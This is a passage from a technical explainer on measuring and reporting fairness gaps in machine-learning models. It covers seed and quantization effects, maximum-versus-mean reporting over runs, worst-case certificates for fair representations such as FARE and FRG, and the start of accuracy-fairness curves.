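Both changes in the larger language model appeared in an audit of employment predictions by sex. With 8-bit numbers, the model's demographic parity distance fell from 0.057 to 0.042 and its equalized odds distance from 0.052 to 0.039, so it passed both tests that it had failed. But the 8-bit version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the parity distance was 0.054, which fails the test, and the equalized odds distance was 0.048. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the 8-bit version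 is fairer.

They also retrained their neural network once per task with a new seed, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| What changed | Decisions changed per dataset | Largest change in a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0 to 31 | 0.002 |
| Cheaper settings for running the model | 8 to 860 | 0.039 |
| New training seed | 1,587 to 2,594 | 0.059 |

The new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of decisions. It changed no pass-fail verdicts, but six verdicts from other statistical tests. One new seed per task is too few to estimate the usual size of the effect.

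Numerical settings change the gap less than retraining does here, but a company can change them after an audit without changing the model's name or version. It could also try several settings and report the one that passes. Zhang and Chu therefore recommend that the auditor choose the permitted settings before scoring anyone, and report the range of gaps across those settings separately from the sampling interval.

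## Reporting the maximum gap over repeated training runs

Repeated training runs of the same method can give different gaps, and some papers summarize them by reporting the largest. This practice comes from research on fair representations. A representation is a transformed version of the data, and an encoder is the function that produces it. The owner of the data trains the encoder to remove information about the sensitive attribute while keeping other information that helps predict the label. Other people then train their own classifiers, called downstream classifiers, on the representation instead of the original data.

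Gupta and colleagues tested encoders in this way in 2021:

1. Train the encoder on the training data. In their experiments, it turned each person's record into eight numbers.
2. Fix the encoder and use it to transform the training and test data.
3. Rescale each of the eight numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Train a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, to predict the label from the representation. Do this five times with different random seeds.
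5. Measure the accuracy and the demographic parity distance of each of the five classifiers on the test data.
6. Report the mean of the five accuracies and the largest of the five distances.

On Adult, with two groups, step 6 takes a maximum only over runs. On Heritage Health, with nine age groups, the reported figure is a maximum over both groups and runs.

They wanted to assess the representation rather than any one classifier, so they used mean accuracy to indicate "most likely performance" and the maximum gap to indicate "worst-case bias". Reporting the maximum makes sense for a data owner who promises a small gap to everyone who uses the data. If one user in five gets a large gap, the owner has broken that promise, even if the other four get almost none.

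Calling the maximum gap over five training runs "worst-case" overstates it. If the runs differ only in their random seeds, a sixth run is as likely as any of the first five to have the largest gap of the six, so it has a one in six chance of exceeding the reported maximum, whatever the distribution of the gaps (ignoring ties). This chance applies only to a user who trains the same small network on the same data. Another kind of classifier could have a much larger gap, and a limit that covers every classifier requires a different calculation.

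### Later versions of the protocol

*Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024) also reports mean accuracy and maximum demographic parity distance over five runs, but each run repeats the whole training process, so the maximum includes variation in the fairness method itself. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly follows Gupta and colleagues and uses five runs with random seeds. It trains the encoder and classifier together, so each run presumably retrains both.

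Other recent papers run similar experiments but average the gap as well as the accuracy. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, fix the representation, train a classifier on it and average over ten replications. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trains an encoder and classifier together, then discards the classifier, trains a new one on the fixed representation and reports means over 20 replications. *MUtE* (2026) averages over five runs. Kenfack and colleagues train three kinds of downstream classifier and average over three seeds. Averaging was already in use in 2022, when Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta, in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, averaged over 15 seeds for a method that adds random noise during training to protect privacy.

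The inconsistency matters because these papers test each other's methods. Tayebi and colleagues tested Gupta and colleagues' method on Adult and reported the largest of five gaps, while Zhou and colleagues tested it on the same dataset and reported the mean of ten. A lower figure from Zhou and colleagues wouldn't show that the method had worked better in their test. *MUtE* is also hard to compare with the other papers because it sums the differences over all possible predictions, which gives twice the usual demographic parity distance when there are two possible predictions.

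### Four summaries of the same 15 runs

Suppose a researcher trains three encoders with the same method, and then five classifiers on each:

| Encoder | Gaps in the five runs | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

There are at least four ways to reduce these 15 gaps to one number:

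| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of all 15 gaps | 0.12 | What is the largest gap that anyone observed? |
| Mean of the three maxima | 0.10 | If five users train classifiers on one encoder, how large is the largest of their gaps, on average? |
| Maximum of the three means | 0.07 | What gap does a user get on average with the worst of these encoders? |
| Mean of all 15 gaps | 0.063 | What gap does a user get on average with an encoder picked at random? |

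A paper could call any of the first three "the maximum gap over runs". The choice affects which encoder looks best. Encoder 2 has the lowest maximum but the highest mean, so a company would release encoder 2 if it chose by the maximum, and encoder 1 or 3 if it chose by the mean.

The mean of the maxima can be smaller than the maximum of the means. If two encoders had a gap of 0.02 in every run and a third had 0.12 in every run, the mean of the maxima would be 0.053 and the maximum of the means would be 0.12. Which is larger depends on whether the gap varies more between encoders or between classifiers trained on the same encoder.

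The order of averaging and taking the maximum also matters for equalized odds, because each run's distance is the larger of two gaps. Suppose the gap in true positive rate is 0.10 and the gap in false positive rate is 0.02 in one run, and the values are swapped in the next. The equalized odds distance is 0.10 in both runs, so its mean is 0.10. But if we average each gap over the runs first, both averages are 0.06, so their maximum is also 0.06. By Jensen's inequality, averaging first can lower the result but never raise it. A paper that reports only the mean true positive gap and the mean false positive gap therefore gives readers only a lower bound on the mean equalized odds distance.

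### More runs, larger maximum

The maximum gap can only rise or stay the same as runs are added. The table shows how far the maximum lies above the mean, on average, when the gaps are normally distributed. The third column applies this to a method whose gaps have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Runs | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected maximum | Chance that the next run exceeds it |
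|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.077 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.083 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.091 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.097 | 1 in 21 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.110 | 1 in 101 |

The method is equally fair in every row. A second method with a mean gap of 0.065 and the same standard deviation is slightly less fair, but its expected maximum over five runs is 0.088, so it looks fairer than the first method, whose expected maximum over 20 runs is 0.097.

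The normal approximation is poor when the gaps are close to zero, since gaps can't be negative. But whatever the distribution of the gaps, maxima from unequal numbers of runs can't be compared. If two teams run the same method, one five times and the other 20 times, each of the 25 runs is equally likely to produce the largest gap, so the second team has an 80% chance of reporting the larger maximum. A team that reports its maximum gap therefore has an incentive to do fewer runs.

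If the individual gaps are available, we can correct for this. Suppose one method has $N$ runs and the other has only $k$. Sort the first method's gaps from smallest to largest, $g_{(1)}, \dots, g_{(N)}$. The average maximum over all possible sets of $k$ of its runs is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} g_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For encoder 1, the average maximum of two runs is 0.073, while the maximum of all five is 0.10. The correction can only adjust a maximum to a smaller number of runs. We can't estimate the maximum of 20 runs from five without assuming a particular distribution.

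A maximum is also less precise than a mean. If the gap is normally distributed across runs, the standard deviation of the mean of five runs is 0.45 times that of a single run, and that of the maximum is 0.67 times. With 20 runs, these ratios fall to 0.22 and 0.53, so extra runs improve the precision of the mean much more than that of the maximum.

Changing the test data between runs raises the expected maximum further. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the parity distance was 0.275, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.04 from retraining alone and 0.049 with sampling error included. If all five runs use the same test data, the expected maximum is about 0.32. With new test data each time, it is about 0.33, because some runs have large gaps only through sampling error. Shared test data still has sampling error, but that error shifts all five gaps in roughly the same direction.

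The smallest gap also depends on the number of runs. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) studies a company that keeps retraining a model to find a less discriminatory version. This can work because retraining often changes the gap much more than the accuracy. Each retraining tends to gain less than the one before, and the paper proposes stopping when an upper limit on the gain falls below a level the company chooses. A company can legitimately choose the model with the smallest gap, but when a paper reports the smallest gap without stating the number of runs, readers learn little about the method.

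An ordinary significance test is misleading for two runs picked because they differ most, just as it is for two groups picked that way. Ginjala and colleagues therefore used the difference between their two most different seeds only to describe the size of the effect. They used a permutation test on all the runs to check whether the seed mattered.

### Mean accuracy beside maximum gap

The accuracy and the gap in Gupta and colleagues' protocol need not belong to the same model. Take the five runs on encoder 1 and two possible sets of accuracies:

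| Run | Gap | Accuracy, case 1 | Accuracy, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In both cases, the protocol gives an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.10, although no run produced that combination. In case 1, the run with the largest gap is also the most accurate, perhaps because it made more use of information related to the sensitive attribute. The reported pair understates that run's accuracy. In case 2, training may have gone badly in run 5, and the reported pair hides that run's low accuracy.

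It is reasonable to report average accuracy alongside the maximum gap, even though the two numbers don't describe one model, because a data owner with many users can expect average accuracy across them but may have to answer for each user's gap separately. This doesn't justify plotting the numbers as a single point, which readers will naturally take for one model. Adding the accuracy of the run with the largest gap would solve the problem.

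In a separate table, Tayebi and colleagues report "the best accuracy corresponding to the worst-case scenario of demographic parity". Their supervised method has an accuracy of 84.4% and a distance of 0.0255 on Adult, compared with 84.5% and 0.1855 for an ordinary neural network. The description leaves unclear whether the accuracy and distance in each pair come from the same run. The accuracies look like those of single runs, because nine of the ten for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people, are multiples of half a percentage point. Single runs on a test set of 200 people would produce this pattern, but averages over five runs usually wouldn't. If the highest accuracy came from one run and the largest distance from another, the pair would overstate the accuracy of the least fair model.

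### Gaps that cancel between runs

Suppose group A's selection rate is 0.05 higher than group B's in one run and 0.05 lower in the next. The mean of the absolute gaps is 0.05, but the signed gaps average zero even though both models selected the two groups at different rates.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers on Adult to withstand small malicious changes to the data while limiting the difference between men's and women's average scores. They measured equal opportunity as men's true positive rate minus women's, so a negative value favors women. For logistic regression under the strongest attack, at one setting of the limit, three seeds gave −6.49, +3.05 and −4.78 percentage points. The mean is −2.74 points, but the mean absolute gap is 4.77 points and the maximum absolute gap is 6.49.

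Without the limit, the mean was +16.06 points, and the standard deviation of 4.42 is too small for any of the three runs to have been negative, so the mean absolute gap was also 16.06. The limit therefore appears to have reduced the gap by 83% when measured by the signed mean, but by only 70% when measured by the mean absolute gap. Rivas and Frank published the standard deviation of the constrained runs, 5.09 points, which is larger than their mean, so readers can see that the direction may vary. They also published each seed's result, which shows that one of the three models still favored men.

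The signed mean is still useful because it shows whether a method tends to favor one group. It is also the right calculation for a company that picks one of several models at random for each decision, an arrangement called a mixture. The mixture's selection rate in each group is the average of the models' rates, so a mixture of the two models above has a gap of zero, although each model alone has a gap of 0.05.

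Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, report both versions. They fitted decision rules on ten random splits of each dataset and measured unfairness as the demographic parity distance plus the equalized odds distance. They then divided this sum by the smallest value possible for a rule that distinguishes positive from negative cases equally well, so the best possible ratio is 1.

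| Dataset | Mixture of the ten rules | Mean over the ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| COMPAS | 1.87 | 2.60 |
| ACSIncome, California | 1.005 | 1.10 |

The mean is higher because noise increases each rule's absolute gaps, while some of the noise cancels in the mixture. Matsui Smola and Smola say that a single rule lies between the two.

The choice affected the conclusion. They tested whether the rules were further from the minimum than chance would explain. On Adult and COMPAS, the p-value was 0.11 for the mixture and 0.045 for the mean, so only the mean gave a significant result at the 5% level. They state that they chose the mixture after seeing the figures, and report both sets of p-values.

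### Alternatives to the maximum

The most common alternative to the maximum is the mean with the standard deviation. The mean doesn't rise or fall systematically with the number of runs, and the standard deviation lets readers estimate the maximum for any number of runs. Encoder 1 has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.023, which imply an expected maximum of 0.087 over five runs, but the actual maximum was 0.10. The estimate is too low because one run was far from the rest, which the mean and standard deviation don't show. Some papers give the standard error instead, which for five runs is less than half the standard deviation, so it is important to say which one the "±" refers to.

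A high quantile, such as the gap that 90% of runs stay below, is closer to what people want from a worst case. Unlike the maximum, the true quantile doesn't depend on how many runs a researcher does, but estimating it takes many runs. The largest of five gaps has only a 41% chance of reaching the true 90th percentile, while the largest of 29 has a 95% chance. The maximum over 29 runs is therefore an upper limit on the 90th percentile with 95% confidence, for any distribution of gaps.

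If there is a fixed tolerance, researchers can count how often a method's gap exceeds it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* does this with 20 randomly drawn training sets per method. It reports the mean gap, its standard deviation, and the share of trials in which the gap exceeded the tolerance. The paper's own method aims to keep this share to 10% or less. The share is easy to interpret, but 20 trials are too few to verify the 10% limit, because a method that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20. The share also doesn't distinguish a gap just above the tolerance from a much larger one, so the mean or maximum gap is still needed.

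The best option is usually to show every run. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports means and standard deviations, and for one of its main experiments it also includes a table of results for each seed. On most datasets, the results varied much less between seeds than between methods. The exception was Communities & Crime, which has only 400 test cases. There, the error-rate gap varied about as much between seeds as between methods, so that comparison deserves little weight.

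A chart can show the same information. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) draws a bar for the mean over 11 seeds, a point for each seed, and lines from the minimum to the maximum. Its chart shows how often each method beat the others, but the same design would work for gaps.

For comparing methods, the mean is better than the maximum because it is more precise and doesn't favor a method that was run fewer times. The maximum is worth adding when a single bad run could do serious harm, since readers can't tell from a mean of 0.06 that the run on encoder 3 had a gap of 0.12. Listing all five gaps takes hardly more space than reporting a mean and a standard deviation, and readers can calculate any of these summaries from them.

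### What makes a maximum reproducible

Someone who wants to check a published maximum needs to know how many runs it covers and which of them, if any, the researchers left out. Dropping a run because training "failed" can remove exactly the gap that the maximum should include. The paper should also state:

- what changed between runs (the encoder, the classifier, the training data, the test data or several of these), with the seeds, code and software versions
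- the formula for the gap in a single run, including how it combines groups and label classes and whether it is signed
- the order of averaging and maximizing, if there are several encoders or data splits
- which run or runs the accuracy comes from
- whether the researchers chose the method's settings before or after seeing the test results

For the three encoders, a complete statement could read: "The maximum gap was 0.12. This is the largest absolute difference in selection rate between men and women on the test data in any of 15 runs. The runs combined encoder seeds 0 to 2 with classifier seeds 0 to 4. All runs used the same training and test data, and we excluded none. We chose all settings on the validation data. The run with the largest gap had an accuracy of 0.85, and the mean accuracy was 0.84." The code, the software versions and a table of all 15 gaps can go in an appendix.

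## The largest gap any classifier could have on a representation

Anyone who receives a representation can train any model on it, so the largest gap in five runs of one small neural network is a lower bound on the largest gap a user could produce. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* distinguishes two kinds of user. An indifferent user wants accurate predictions and doesn't think about fairness, while an adversarial user sets out to discriminate. A data owner who wants to guard against both needs to know the largest gap over all classifiers, including those nobody has trained.

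### Deriving the maximum

Suppose the representation can take only finitely many values, called cells. Let $a_i$ be the share of group A that falls in cell $i$, and $b_i$ the share of group B. A downstream classifier sees only a person's cell, so it amounts to a set $C$ of cells that it accepts. Its demographic parity distance is

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|\sum_{i \in C} (a_i - b_i)\right|.$$

The maximum follows in three steps:

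1. Add up the positive differences $a_i - b_i$ and call the total $T$. Each group's shares sum to 1, so the negative differences add up to $-T$.
2. For any set $C$, the sum therefore lies between $-T$ and $T$, and the distance is at most $T$.
3. A classifier that accepts exactly the cells where $a_i > b_i$ has a distance of $T$, so no smaller limit would hold.

$T$ is the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$, here between the groups' representations instead of their scores. For continuous representations, an integral replaces the sum. Random decisions can't exceed this limit either, because accepting a cell half the time adds only half of that cell's difference to the gap.

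Take a representation with three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Difference | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The maximum distance is 0.2. Four of the eight possible classifiers reach it, and the other four have a distance of 0. One classifier with a distance of 0 accepts cells 1 and 3 and so selects 70% of each group, which means a data owner who tested only that classifier would see perfect parity.

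The classifier with the largest gap is also the best at guessing which group people belong to. To see why, treat "accept" as a guess of group A and "reject" as a guess of group B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each group that the classifier guesses correctly. If the selection rates are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(s_A + 1 - s_B)$, so

$$s_A - s_B = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1.$$

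In the example, suppose we guess group A in cells 1 and 2 and group B in cell 3. We are right for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the balanced accuracy is 0.6, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for balanced accuracy when one group is much larger. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* reports that a neural network guessed patients' age group from the paper's learned representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% from always guessing the larger group. Those two figures are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.68, depending on how the errors divide between the groups.

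### The equalized odds version

For equalized odds, we do the same calculation separately for each label. The total variation distance between qualified members of the two groups is the largest possible gap in true positive rate, and the distance between unqualified members is the largest possible gap in false positive rate. The larger of these two distances is the largest equalized odds distance any classifier could have.

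If a paper adds or averages the two gaps, the same calculation gives an upper limit that no classifier may be able to reach. Suppose the groups' cell shares differ by +0.2, −0.2 and 0 among qualified people, and by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2 among unqualified people. Each gap has a maximum of 0.2, so the upper limit on their sum is 0.4. But the two maxima require different classifiers, and the largest sum a single classifier can have is 0.3.

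The equalized odds limit also applies only to the task whose labels it uses. A parity limit uses no labels, so it holds for every task, including those the data owner hasn't thought of.

### Adversaries as estimators of the worst case

Data owners don't know the exact distributions, so they can't calculate $T$ directly. They commonly train an adversary, a model that predicts the group from the representation. In adversarial training, the encoder is trained alongside the adversary to make the adversary's predictions less accurate. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* proves that the best possible adversary's score is an upper bound on the gap of every downstream classifier. But a trained adversary may be far from the best possible one, and a weak adversary makes the representation look fairer than it is.

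Gupta and colleagues found that this happens in practice. On Adult, they tested two adversarial methods whose designers had reported almost no remaining information about sex. A neural network with the same architecture as the original adversary couldn't predict sex from the representation at all. But when they rescaled each number in the representation, as in their five-run protocol, and trained the same kind of network again, it predicted sex easily. Some of these representations led to larger gaps than training a network on the original data without any fairness method.

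Rescaling can be undone exactly, so it adds no information and leaves the total variation distance unchanged. If one number in the representation is 5.0001 for every man and 5.0000 for every woman, the largest possible gap is 1, but a neural network may not learn to use such a tiny difference until rescaling magnifies it. Adding a similar rescaling step inside the adversary during training made little difference.

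The measured gap also depends on the type of downstream classifier. On Adult, a few representations from the 2018 method gave small gaps with logistic regression or a support vector machine, but Gupta and colleagues found that neural networks and random forests made unfair predictions from them.

For some encoders, even a better adversary can miss the largest gap. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove that if an encoder gives every distinct record a distinct representation, there are populations in which the largest gap is 1 but any adversary built from a finite sample has a gap of 0. The adversary learns the groups of the people in the sample, but nobody else shares their representations, so it can't use the sample to predict the groups of new people. Even when the representation has finitely many cells, estimating the largest gap requires a sample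 with many more people than cells.

Their solution is to add random noise to the representation, so that different people's representations overlap. If $r$ is the greatest length of a representation before noise, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes, the best estimate of the maximum is off by at most

$$2e^{r^2/2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_B}}\right)$$

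on average. With 10,000 people in each group and $r = \sigma$, this is 0.07. With a third as much noise, it is 3.6, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

### FARE: a certificate from finitely many cells

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) instead restricts the encoder to a finite number of cells. The aim is a certificate that holds with a stated probability for the data owner's actual sample, whereas the noise result only bounds the average error over many samples.

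FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of questions about their features. The questions are chosen to separate the labels, as in an ordinary tree, but also to leave both groups well represented in each cell. A setting controls how much weight the second goal gets. Everyone in a cell receives the same representation. In one tree with six cells, one cell held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

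Because there are finitely many cells, the best adversary is easy to describe: in each cell, it guesses the group that is more likely to fall there. If $p_i$ is the share of all people in cell $i$, $q_i(g)$ is group $g$'s share of that cell, and $q(g)$ is its share of the population, the best balanced accuracy is

$$\sum_i p_i \max\left(\frac{q_i(A)}{2q(A)}, \frac{q_i(B)}{2q(B)}\right).$$

The certificate replaces these unknown quantities with cautious estimates:

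1. Calculate an interval for each group's share of the population from the training data, with a 0.5% chance of error.
2. Use the validation data, which played no part in building the tree, to calculate an interval for the group shares in each cell. The chance that any of these intervals is wrong is at most 4%. The ends of the intervals give an upper limit $t_i$ on the term for each cell.
3. Average $t_i$ over the people in the test data, and add a margin for sampling error, with another 0.5% chance of error. The result is $S$, an upper limit on the best balanced accuracy.
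4. The certificate is $2S - 1$. The chances of error add up to 5%, so it holds with at least 95% confidence.

We can apply this to the three-cell example, assuming the groups are known to be equally large. The true terms are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.667. If the validation and test data each contain 2,000 people, in exactly the expected proportions, the upper limits are about 0.667, 0.551 and 0.714. Their weighted average is 0.646, and adding the margin gives 0.652. The certificate is therefore 0.30, compared with a true maximum of 0.20. With 200,000 people in each data set, the certificate would be 0.21.

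With more than two groups, the same procedure runs on every pair, so nine age groups would need 36 certificates. The allowed error for each pair is also smaller.

### Testing the certificate with 24 more classifiers

Jovanović and colleagues examined one representation of the Heritage Health data more closely. A small neural network trained on it predicted the Charlson Index with 79.3% accuracy. Its largest demographic parity distance in five runs was 26.2%, compared with a certificate of 39.1%.

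They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, including logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and larger neural networks. They trained half to predict the label and half to predict the patient's age group, as an adversarial user would. Some classifiers trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, and the adversarial ones could be very unfair, but all 24 had gaps below 39.1%.

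The 24 classifiers are stronger evidence that the 26.2% figure is too low than that the certificate is correct. They show that a maximum over five runs can be too low even when nobody intends to discriminate. But testing a finite number of classifiers can't establish that the certificate covers every other classifier. Whether it does depends on the proof and on the new people coming from the same population as the sample.

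As with an interval for a measured gap, the 95% confidence no longer holds if the data owner publishes the lowest of many certificates. If the owner compares 20 encoders, each certificate should have a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, so that all 20 hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

### FRG: choosing the limit in advance

FARE calculates a limit after building the encoder. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, from October 2025, presents a method called FRG that lets the data owner choose the limit $\varepsilon$ and the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ first. It works as follows:

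1. Set aside 10% of the training data for a fairness test.
2. Use the other 90% to train an encoder that preserves as much information as possible and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Train an adversary on the same 90% to predict the group from the representation.
4. Apply the adversary to the data set aside. Pair people from the two groups, and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference between the adversary's predictions for them.
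5. If the whole interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, release the encoder. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The method doesn't try another encoder after a failure, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

The paper justifies its choice of adversary with a formula for the parity distance:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \frac{|\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, S)|}{\text{Var}(S)},$$

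where $S$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the covariance between acceptance and group is 0.066 and the variance of the group variable is 0.24, which gives 0.275 as before. The variance is fixed, so the adversary with the largest covariance also has the largest gap.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The people in the data must be independent draws from the population in which others will use the encoder, the sample must be large enough for the t-test that produces the interval, and the adversary must be the best possible.

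The third assumption is the weakest, because FRG uses a trained neural network that only approximates the best adversary. Training this network separately, after the encoder is finished, is safer than using the adversary from joint training, but the networks that failed to predict sex before rescaling were also trained separately. If FRG's adversary is weaker than the best one, the real failure rate could be higher than $\delta$, and the fairness test wouldn't reveal it.

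The paper compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Heritage Health and California income data, with $\delta = 0.1$. It used limits from 0.04 to 0.16 for the first two datasets and from 0.16 to 0.48 for the third. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the other methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute. Some met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data.

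FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than $\varepsilon$, and its predictions tended to be worse than FRG's, especially for small limits. The paper counts the loose certificates against FARE, which is fair when judging usefulness. But FARE's guarantee is stronger because, unlike FRG's, it doesn't depend on finding the best adversary.

An earlier version of FRG, presented in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), did not use an adversary. It limited the mutual information between the representation and the group, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Gupta and colleagues had proved that if this mutual information is low, every classifier's gap is small. However, the available estimates of mutual information are so conservative that the method sacrifices far more predictive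 performance than necessary. When the 2025 paper tested this version on Adult with a limit of 0.2, the gaps were close to zero and the predictions were relatively poor.

### Why a finite list of criteria is not enough

An auditor could check a list of fairness criteria, such as equal selection rates at several thresholds, instead of looking for the worst classifier. In *The Pokémon Theorem* (May 2026), Matsui Smola and Smola prove that passing such a list never establishes that the groups have the same distribution of features. Each criterion in their main theorem compares the two groups' averages of some function of the features. If the groups' distributions differ but satisfy every criterion on the list, they always violate some other criterion.

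In the three-cell example, the groups have equal selection rates under a classifier that accepts cells 1 and 3, and under one that accepts only cell 2. An auditor who checked only these two classifiers would find no gap, but a classifier that accepts only cell 1 has a gap of 0.2.

This doesn't contradict FARE. With three cells, equal shares in cells 1 and 2 imply equal shares in cell 3, so two well-chosen checks are enough to show that the distributions are the same. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite number of criteria is enough when all the possible criteria are combinations of a finite set. The theorem is a problem for representations with infinitely many possible values, where any finite list of criteria leaves some differences unchecked.

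They also calculate how much unfairness could remain after the best $m$ checks, which cover the directions in which the data vary most. Under their assumptions, the worst case shrinks in proportion to $m^{-\alpha r}$, where $\alpha$ describes how quickly the variation falls from one direction to the next and $r$ describes how strongly the difference between the groups is concentrated in the directions with the most variation. With $\alpha = 2$ and $r = \frac{1}{2}$, doubling the number of checks halves the worst case. The worst case never reaches zero, but it may become negligible. On COMPAS, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two checks.

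A further theorem extends to whole representations the rule that no informative classifier can have both distances at zero when base rates differ. For a single classifier, the approximate version is

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \leq \frac{\Delta_{DP} + \Delta_{EO}}{|b_A - b_B|}$$

in each group, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the base rates. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.25, a data owner who limits both distances to 0.05 also prevents every user from building a classifier whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than 0.4. The original example classifier had a difference of 0.6 in group A.

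### What a certificate costs

FARE's certificates get looser as the number of cells grows, because each cell contains fewer people. Jovanović and colleagues measured this with a setting that gives accuracy more weight than fairness:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured distance | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 0.802 | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.810 | 0.062 | 0.229 |
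| 50 | 0.812 | 0.058 | 0.303 |

Going from 3 to 50 cells adds 2.6 percentage points of accuracy and lowers the measured distance, but it more than doubles the certificate. The table doesn't show how much of the certificate's increase comes from wider intervals and how much from cells that reveal more about the group.

Certificates can be especially loose when people use a representation for new tasks. On five other predictions from the Heritage Health data, the most accurate FARE classifiers with a measured distance of at most 0.05 had certificates between 0.12 and 0.57. A limit of 0.57 is valid but too high to reassure most regulators.

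The cells also discard information that could improve predictions. FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points lower than a network's accuracy when trained on the original data, and doubling the data didn't eliminate the difference. Some accuracy loss is unavoidable with any representation that guarantees a small gap. A group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. So if two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.25 and no classifier can have a gap above 0.10, their error rates must add up to at least 0.15.

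FRG has the same problem when the limit is strict. On Adult, with $\varepsilon = 0.035$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the outcome depended on the size of the extra safety margin used when choosing an encoder. With a small margin, FRG never returned an encoder. With a larger one, it returned an encoder in at least 90% of trials, but the AUC was only 0.59, and with a still larger margin the AUC fell to 0.50. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

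Neither method protects against a change in the population. Suppose group A's shares in the three cells shift to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and group B's to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The largest possible gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, although the encoder is the same. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on California data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, the results got somewhat worse. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* points out that a parity certificate still holds if only the labels change.

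The population can also change because of how someone uses the representation. A certificate for all of California doesn't cover a lender that operates in one city, or an employer that considers only people with a degree. It also doesn't cover classifiers that use other data besides the representation. If a user adds zip codes from another source, the gap can exceed the certified limit and be as large as 1, the maximum.

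A certificate is therefore most useful when the data owner has a large sample, the users will work with the same population, and the owner can prevent them from adding other data. A bank that trains and uses a single model has less need for a certificate.

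## How accuracy-fairness curves are drawn and where they mislead

Most fairness methods have a setting, such as the limit on the number of cells in FARE, that trades accuracy for a smaller gap. A single trained model shows only one outcome of that trade, so researchers draw an accuracy-fairness curve by training the method at several settings and plotting each model's accuracy against its gap.

### From settings to a curve

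The setting is often a weight. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, describe methods that train a model to minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The unfairness term is usually a smooth substitute for the gap, commonly the difference between the groups' average scores. The gap itself jumps whenever someone's score crosses the threshold, and the usual training algorithms need a quantity that changes smoothly.

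Suppose we train five models on the loan data and measure each one:

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Demographic parity distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.805 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.200 |
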